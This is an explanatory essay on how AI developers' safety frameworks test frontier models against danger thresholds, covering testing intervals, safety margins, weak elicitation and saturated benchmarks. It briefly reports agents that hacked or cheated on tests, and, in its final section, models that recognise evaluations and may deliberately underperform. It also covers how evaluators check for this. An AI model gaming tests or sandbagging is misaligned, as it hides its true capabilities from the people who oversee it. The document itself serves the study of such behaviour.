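# How an AI model can cross a danger threshold between safety assessments

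## What the thresholds are and how a model can cross one unnoticed

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a handful of dangerous abilities, usually helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. A safety framework is the published policy in which a company names these abilities, explains how it will test for them and says what it will do if a model has one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework followed.

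At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached.

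### The if-then rule

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives its general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to install them.

The example there concerns weapons advice. Suppose a model's advice would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has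 the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do this should not release or even store the model.

The level of ability in the "if" half is called a capability threshold. The developer sets it in advance, at the point where it judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Google calls it a "critical capability level". For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

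Part of the rule's appeal is that people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can both accept it, since it requires little beyond testing until the capability arrives. But the rule depends heavily on that testing, because no safeguards follow if nobody notices that the capability has arrived.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a further decision about whether, with safeguards added, the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or train it further. (The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) If the developer doesn't notice the crossing, it doesn't make this decision, and the model keeps running with safeguards meant for a less capable model.

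At least one developer has also softened the "then" half. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it separated the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.

### What a threshold can measure

A developer could define a threshold by something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) sets out the options. It argues for setting any threshold in advance, partly because safeguards against weapons and cyber risks may take a lot of money and time to prepare, and because a company with no threshold to work towards will make its decisions ad hoc.

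A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Anyone with access to the training records can measure it, and so far models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But computation is only a rough guide to capability. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation than people thought necessary, so a compute threshold misses some small, harmful models. It also flags many large models that evaluators then find harmless. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

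A risk threshold caps the estimated harm itself, expressed as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. No other type of threshold is tied as directly to what people care about. Aviation regulators use this approach when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of data and failure modes that engineers understand. AI developers have neither, and somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

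Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which indicates danger better than the size of its training run and is easier to measure than expected deaths. Their drawback is that the same ability can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who gets the model and what else they need to cause harm. The Forum considers them a workable compromise and says this is why they became the most common type. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks.

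Meta adopted the brief's last type, the outcome-based threshold. The developer lists intolerable outcomes, writes threat scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one. The scenarios stay useful as models change, and they work better for abilities that have both good and bad uses. The weakness is the requirement that the model "uniquely" enable the outcome. In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum warned of "risk creep" wherever developers judge a model only by what it adds to the tools already available. Each new model adds too little to count as a new risk, but the total risk keeps rising. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 tools, avoids this, but it holds a careful company back when others don't use one.

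The February brief leaves open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold, and it doesn't discuss how often to test. Determining this has proved hard. Anthropic found its own pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early-warning alert, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold.

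Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often rely on private tests and that their thresholds differ in kind. In the versions the paper compared, OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depended on what the model can do, while Google's depended on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore be over OpenAI's threshold and under Google's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

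### How developers assess a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes the methods its members mostly use.

The assessment that takes the least work is a relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares the new model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with those of a model it has already examined. The new model can pass if it consistently scores lower than a model the developer judged safe without special safeguards. It can also pass if it matches a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided it gets the same safeguards. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. They work while models are far from the threshold. Near the threshold, the comparison offers less reassurance because a small gain on a benchmark might correspond to a large gain in the ability that matters. Benchmarks also become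 less useful as they reach saturation, when models score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart or rule anything out.

A bottleneck assessment starts with experts' views on what stops people from causing severe harm today. If the obstacle for a would-be bioterrorist is practical laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures, often comparing its performance with that of PhD-level specialists. Testing a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive it, and longer if they find something that needs a closer look. The experts may have picked the wrong obstacle. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, so they can miss what an attacker could do with two models that have complementary strengths.

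The most realistic method is the threat simulation assessment, in which people or models work through a large part of an attack in a safe form. Novices might attempt a core sequence of laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, some with the model's help and others with only ordinary online resources. The difference in their success directly measures what the model adds. Such studies are extremely resource-intensive, and the Forum doubts that running one on every model is feasible or would tell developers much. It suggests that developers instead run studies periodically and apply the results to similar models. This becomes a problem when models change quickly. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial of this sort and reported that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

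How early a developer needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, so testing close to the release date can be early enough. Other dangers require earlier testing because they can arise during training or internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. A model able to act autonomously might do something unexpected inside the company, one that is good at deception could undermine the tests, and one that would be valuable to a sophisticated attacker is a target for theft as soon as its weights exist.

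### How a crossing goes unnoticed

Most simply, a model can cross a threshold unnoticed by improving between tests. The assessment interval is the time, or the growth in capability, that a developer allows between full assessments. During that interval, developers can watch signals that take less effort to measure, such as benchmark scores during training, and the Forum reports that some have begun to build dashboards for this. It also says that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability. Testers can also miss a crossing if they examine a snapshot of a model that is still in training and then rely on automatic checks to show that the finished version hasn't changed much. The Forum calls those techniques "not yet reliable". Some models get no full assessment because their training computation falls below a cut-off.

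A model may also have been above the threshold when it was tested but scored too low for the test to show it. Testers use elicitation to draw out a model's best performance, which involves trying different prompts, giving it tools, allowing it extra attempts or training it further on the task. If they do this badly, the score reflects their effort more than the model's ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer says it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has a dangerous capability.

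A model can also cross a threshold when somebody improves it after an accurate test. A post-training enhancement is an improvement made after the main training, such as fine-tuning (a further round of training on a narrower set of examples), better tools or more computation per answer. Users and outside researchers find these too, often soon after a release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Enhancements can leave the weights that passed the assessment unchanged. The Forum therefore advises developers to leave some room for better techniques, or to treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

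### How large the margin has to be

Because developers cannot test constantly, they set an alert threshold, a lower level of ability that a model should reach before the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin, which Anthropic and Google call a buffer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says its alert thresholds are designed to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

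According to Google DeepMind's safety paper, developers set this distance either in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computation, a training run that uses the method counts as having twice its actual computation. Effective compute tracks capability only roughly, but developers can use it in simple calculations.

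Let M be the margin as a ratio, so that M = 6 means the capability threshold lies at six times the effective compute of the alert threshold. Now take the worst case that still counts as a pass, a model that scores just under the alert threshold. The developer goes back to work. The next assessment starts T months later and takes a months, after which the safeguards need another s months to install. If effective compute grows by a factor g each month, the developer's best model has grown by g^(T+a+s) before the safeguards are working. The first reading may also have been too low, by a factor u, where u = 1 is a perfect test and u = 2 means the model was really as capable as one with twice the effective compute. The margin is large enough only if

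g^(T+a+s) × u ≤ M

Enhancements found after the test go into u as well, so u tends to rise the longer a model is in use.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, the developer tests every six months, testing and safeguards together take two months, and the margin is 6. Effective compute grows about 4.6 times over those eight months. Dividing 6 by 4.6 leaves about 1.3, so the developer is safe if its tests understate the model by no more than about 30 percent. That is a small allowance, given how much better tools can improve a model's performance.

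If the pace doubles, so that tenfold growth takes six months instead of twelve, the model grows about 21.5 times over the same eight months. That far exceeds a margin of 6, even if the tests are perfect. Testing twice as often, every three months, cuts the total delay to five months, but the model still grows about 6.8 times, which is more than the margin allows. To restore the original room for error, the developer would have to test every two months, three times as often as before, because testing and safeguards still take two months. A laboratory study that runs for half a year adds six months of growth, unless the developer acts before the results are in.

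A developer can also halt development when the alarm sounds, which removes s from the exponent. Having safeguards ready in advance does the same. Withholding release also helps against misuse by ordinary users, but it does little about theft or about what a model does during internal deployment. None of these measures makes up for a reading that is too low, because then the alarm doesn't sound.

The formula can make a margin look safer than it is, because it assumes smooth growth at a known rate. Real models arrive in steps, and a single training run with a new method can use up most of a margin at once. The growth rate is also clear only in hindsight. In the example, a margin of 6 covers a little over nine months of growth at the first pace and less than five at the doubled one, and a developer that set the margin in a slower year might not notice that it now covered less time. Google may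 test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes its buffer inadequate, but it doesn't say how big the buffer is, so outsiders can't check the inequality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised the same omission in an earlier version of the policy.

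## How often developers test and how much margin they leave

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set numbers for both the assessment interval and the safety margin. Because models come in discrete sizes and serious testing is slow, Anthropic saw a risk of accidentally overshooting a danger threshold. It promised to evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the threshold, and aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. The margin was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during testing.

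In the worst case, a model that barely passes one test grows fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 from the sixfold margin. Anthropic planned to pause training if a model failed a test before the safeguards were ready, so the remaining factor had to cover only growth during testing and any error in the earlier result.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the margin would be too small. If a model passed a threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. The company would then conduct a review and change its policy, perhaps by testing more often. If a model already on sale proved more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. It expected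 that the margin would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. For more dangerous levels of capability, it suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute or leaving a wider margin.

### Elapsed time and growth in capability

Anthropic used two rules because models improve in two ways. Growth in effective compute mostly reflects the main training run, and the company tracked it through measures such as a model's error in predicting unseen text. The three-month rule covered later improvements such as fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it tracks these by calendar time because it has no metric for how much they add.

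Faster progress weakens both rules in different ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, two years of growth would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. The table shows how each pace affects a test schedule.

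| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Growth in six months | 3 times | 9 times |
| Time to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth during one month of testing | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

A fixed testing schedule doesn't adjust for how fast models grow. If a developer tests only every six months, its models grow threefold between tests at the slower pace and ninefold at the faster one. Ninefold growth exceeds a margin of 6, but a compliance check would find nothing wrong because every test would still take place on schedule.

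A rule that requires testing after each fourfold increase adapts to faster progress, since a developer whose models improve twice as fast reaches the next increase in half the time. But the tests still take just as long. If they take a month, then at the slower pace the model grows by a factor of 1.2 during testing. The margin of 1.5 that remains after the fourfold increase covers this growth and still leaves room for an earlier reading that understated the model by about 25 percent. At the faster pace, the model grows by a factor of 1.4 during testing, and the room for error falls to about 4 percent.

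A growth rule also works only for growth that somebody measures. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If a model improves mainly through post-training enhancements, that measure may barely change, leaving only the calendar rule, which sets the same six-month interval however fast the model improves. Rapid improvement after pretraining is therefore the hardest case for this design.

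### From three months to six

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In reviewing the policy's first year, it admitted several lapses, all of which it considered to pose minimal risk. Its most recent round of evaluations had finished three days late, and it said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It later added that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

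A three-day delay hardly matters at any plausible rate of progress, but the reason for it matters more because it points to a trade-off. Anthropic accepted a longer interval (T in the margin inequality) in the hope of a smaller testing error (u). At ninefold growth a year, a model grows by a further factor of 1.7 in the extra three months, so the change makes the company safer only if the better tests remove at least that much error. This is plausible for tests as weak as some of those in 2024, which by the company's own account lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. At the doubled pace, the better tests would have to remove a threefold error to offset any progress that the growth rule did not register.

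The change also made the timing of tests depend more on the growth rule. With a three-month limit, the calendar rule prompts a test first unless effective compute is growing more than 256-fold a year. With a six-month limit, the growth rule prompts a test first whenever growth exceeds 16-fold a year, and the schedule then depends on the company measuring effective compute correctly.

In another lapse, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. To do so, it would have needed to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform, and it couldn't do that confidently with its techniques. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this was acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

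The new policy dropped the fixed margin because, according to Anthropic's change log, the science of evaluations isn't mature enough to predict how large a margin to require. The margin had been the most precise promise in the 2023 policy. It lasted thirteen months, and by the end Anthropic didn't know how to test whether it was keeping that promise. Few outsiders could have found this out if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

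### What replaced the fixed margin

The revised policy required a full assessment to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available post-training enhancements advanced surprisingly fast. Testers also informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. If a model fell just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

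If Anthropic couldn't make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This is a sensible replacement for a number nobody could measure, since uncertainty now counts in favour of stronger safeguards. But the protection depended on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the case was good enough and told the board of a decision to deploy before going ahead.

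Under the new schedule, staff would "routinely" make a preliminary check of whether a model had grown fourfold in effective compute, or accumulated six months of enhancements, since its last full assessment. They would carry out another full assessment only if either had happened. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the word "routinely" problematic. It argued that the new rule was weaker than the original and that a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would have been better.

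In the comments, a member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team replied that the policy already contained that commitment. Another commenter thought the change was meant to specify when testing starts. The old rule had implied that each round must finish within three months of the last, which is awkward for a company that doesn't know how long a round will take. On this reading, Anthropic doesn't quite promise a finished assessment every six months. The critic accepted that the company intended an interval of no more than six months, and objected mainly that loose wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell what it has committed to.

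The critic seems right about the policy's wording. The practical effect was small at the time, because the company aimed to finish testing within about a month of a model meeting either condition. At ninefold growth a year, one month's growth is a factor of 1.2. A late preliminary check would allow more growth, and the policy set no limit on how late it could be.

The critic considered a six-month interval between tests acceptable for the time being, but expected to be uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing the final version of every model before deployment would be safer, though it takes effort, delays releases and gives companies a reason to rush. The Anthropic employee corrected the company's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the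 models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. The wide margin had made up for weak tests, as it is supposed to, but the same tests would offer much less protection for a model near a threshold.

### Risk Reports since 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with one built around Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, the company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy no longer includes the fourfold rule, and its schedule now governs when Anthropic reports to the public. The company still publishes a separate document, called a system card, with new models.

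Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers publicly on a given cut-off date. It covers an unreleased model only if the company deploys it internally and concludes that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from automated research. Any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. An unreleased model whose main danger is weapons advice doesn't qualify on that ground alone, even though someone could steal it.

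Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model when it publicly releases one that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater misalignment or automation risks than any it has analysed in public. This deadline applies however long the model has already been in use. If tests understate the model's risks so much that Anthropic does not make the determination, it does not have to publish an analysis.

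A report's cut-off date may fall up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this gap in July 2026 so that its staff could write thorough reports without having to add very recent changes at short notice. The information in a report can therefore be seven months old when the next one appears. Over seven months, effective compute grows 3.6 times at the ninefold pace and 13 times at the doubled pace, and the updates between reports have to cover that growth.

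Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had a cut-off of July 15. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong guide to the report, points out that the company's most capable model on that date was used only internally. The report calls it Model 2 and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The rule on internal models did some good here, because the public would have learned nothing about Model 2 under a policy that covered only released models.

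The delay is harder to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz commented in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Outside review took longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, appeared on November 5. In the sixteen weeks after the cut-off, effective compute would have roughly doubled at the ninefold pace and quadrupled at the doubled pace.

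Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research includes a test based on the pace of progress. The company will consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. After such a doubling, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before, yet the policy would still allow three to six months between reports. Anthropic can publish sooner if it chooses, and it can act before the doubling shows up in the data because an expected doubling also counts. Anthropic also says in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

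### Other companies' schedules

Google and OpenAI also started with numerical testing intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the 2026 version, Google may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often when progress speeds up, which addresses the main weakness of a calendar rule, at least in principle.

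OpenAI set the shortest interval of the three. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version instead ties assessments to events, including the planned release of a frontier model, the development of an agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability (even if OpenAI uses it only internally), and an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain. This should mean that most new models are assessed before the public can use them, but smaller updates are assessed only if someone notices the gain.

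SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objects to that kind of reliance. Its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. On testing frequency, Anthropic scored 100 percent and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less.

It argues that a developer must not wait until it notices a jump in capability to test. Developers run full assessments partly because everyday use and simple benchmarks can miss such a jump, so a rule that requires testing only after a jump is noticed will fail when a test would be most useful. A fixed schedule at least makes the developer test regularly, but the low scores suggest that most companies hadn't promised to follow one.

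However, SaferAI graded written commitments, and a company's practice can be better or worse than what it commits to. A company with no schedule may still test every model it releases, and Anthropic missed a written deadline. Anthropic earned full marks for its 2025 policy, which included the fourfold and six-month rules that it abandoned two months after the study came out. Elicitation was a separate criterion, so a company could score well on frequency even if its tests understated what its models can do.

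## Why a test can understate what a model can do

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do that task. Failing shows only that the model didn't complete it with a particular prompt, set of tools and limited number of attempts. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A safety framework requires an upper bound, because a developer that keeps its existing safeguards is claiming that the model can't do certain dangerous tasks.

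A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the successes are real. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some runs that appeared to succeed on long tasks, but in which the agent (a model set up to act on its own with tools) had hacked the test or cheated in some other way. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and corrects their scores. Most other mistakes in running a test lower the score.

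### Weak elicitation

The simplest elicitation techniques change the prompt. Testers can include a few solved examples, or ask the model to work through the problem step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). They can also put the model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back.

Another technique, best-of-N sampling, gives the model N attempts and keeps the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

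1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. This matters only if an attacker can recognise a successful attempt. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out quickly whether the code works, but someone with a hundred different laboratory protocols may need weeks to check each one.

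Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to be good at some tasks and very bad at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On those figures, counting only the best attempt at each task would raise its score from roughly half to roughly two thirds. But METR makes only six runs per task, and a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all six more than half the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to do some of the tasks it always failed.

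Some of the weak tests Anthropic ran in 2024 did not use best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting. The company had recorded the gaps in an internal report and said it would now track them systematically. Both techniques had been in the research literature for at least two years, and chain-of-thought prompting takes little more than an extra line in the prompt. Even a company that had promised careful testing left them out, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the tester reports how hard they tried to raise it.

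METR's staff first try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a larger, separate set of tasks and check afterwards that it had enough room to work. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### Improvements that arrive after the test

Even good elicitation uses only the techniques that testers know about. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much post-training enhancements had improved earlier models. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the enhancement.

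For example, researchers trained a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold, and the extra training used about 0.1 percent of the original computation. The table gives some of the other estimates.

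| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
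| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent scaffold | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing which code to submit | About 6 on a coding benchmark | 0.45% | Less than double |

Every technique that Davidson and colleagues could quantify had a gain of about six or more on at least one benchmark. If those figures are taken literally, a single technique could use up Anthropic's original sixfold margin without a new training run.

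There are good reasons not to take the figures literally. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and the researchers who produced those results may have chosen benchmarks that made their methods look better. A large gain can also mean that extra training computation hardly helps on a particular benchmark. Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting came from comparing models that weren't trained efficiently for their size, and other data gave a much lower figure. One curve they fitted implied a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, which they too found hard to believe.

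Many of the gains were also narrow. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and not much else. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several enhancements to the same task would be much smaller than the product of the individual gains. They had little confidence in any single number, but thought the estimates together showed that cheap enhancements improved performance as much as ten to a hundred times more training computation would, which exceeds a margin of six even at the low end.

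These figures are now out of date. Today's models routinely reason step by step and use tools, so an ordinary test already includes much of what the table lists. The margin has to cover future improvements, which could range from the twentyfold gain in cybersecurity that Google DeepMind cited to the modest one that extra attempts would have given GPT-5. A model that scores near zero on a dangerous task has far more room to improve, and it is also the kind that a developer would pass as safe.

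Enhancements are also cheap enough for outsiders to make. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computation to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. They found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01 percent of the original training, or under $5,000 for a model of that size, and suggested a safety buffer for this reason.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A saturated test, on which models score near the maximum, puts no upper bound on what they can do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that a benchmark is just as uninformative at the bottom of its scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. It adds that models now pass quickly through the useful range in between.

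METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-documented case of saturation. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, and then fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and the model itself often works several times faster than a person. If the model fails plenty of long tasks, the data pin h down well. If it passes nearly all of them, h lies beyond the end of the data and the estimate becomes an extrapolation.

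In January 2026, METR tried to stay ahead of this by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the interval to a nearly saturated benchmark and did not take the specific number literally. The results had also become sensitive to the analysis. Correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

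On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for Opus 4.6. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than the overlap suggests, since both attempted the same tasks, but judging whether a model has crossed a threshold requires an absolute measurement. The top of the interval is about 2.7 doublings above the bottom. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range covers almost eleven months of progress, well over the six months that Anthropic's policy had allowed between assessments.

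For METR's next update, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills relevant to automating AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it more than triples in half a year.

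The longer tasks in the new suite can measure more capable models, but most of the times humans need for the suite's tasks are estimates, so the scale is least certain at the level the best models have now reached. The open-ended tasks can be too hard for a simple pass mark to show progress. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers found none of them useful, so every model would have scored zero. METR's graders did record some improvement, from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. But there are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict when models will become good at them.

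*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalyzes METR's time-horizon data under different assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. These results suggest that METR can estimate how fast models are improving with more confidence than how capable they are. The rate of improvement is useful for setting a safety margin, but much less useful for deciding whether a model has used up that margin.

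When tests can't put an upper limit on a model's abilities, evaluators have to use other evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish a limit. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the model's poor choices in an open-ended task, earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one demanding research task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. This is a sensible use of the available evidence, but it leaves the outside evaluator more dependent on the company it is evaluating.

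Another approach is to reason from the trend in capabilities rather than try to measure their exact level. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated capabilities to see whether they could become dangerous within the next six months. This builds a margin into the conclusion, but it assumes that the trend will hold, which it wouldn't if progress accelerated rapidly.

Developers could also pay for harder tests, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that these get more expensive as models improve. One set of graduate-level science questions cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Timing an expert on a month-long task even once costs at least a month of the expert's pay.

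### Models that recognise a test

A test can also understate what a model can do if the model doesn't try its best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Recognising a test makes the score misleading only if the model then holds back. This error is worse than the others because a larger margin or harder tasks may not fix it, since a model that holds back could score low on any test it recognises.

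Evaluators look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. They read the reasoning it writes out before answering and look for odd patterns, such as failing a task that is easier than others it has passed. They can also train the model a little on the task. If its score then rises more than so little training should allow, the earlier score was too low, whether the cause was deliberate underperformance or a bad prompt.

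METR took the first approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It read samples of GPT-5's reasoning and asked OpenAI about the model's training. GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, but METR found no sign that it was holding back enough to change the conclusions.

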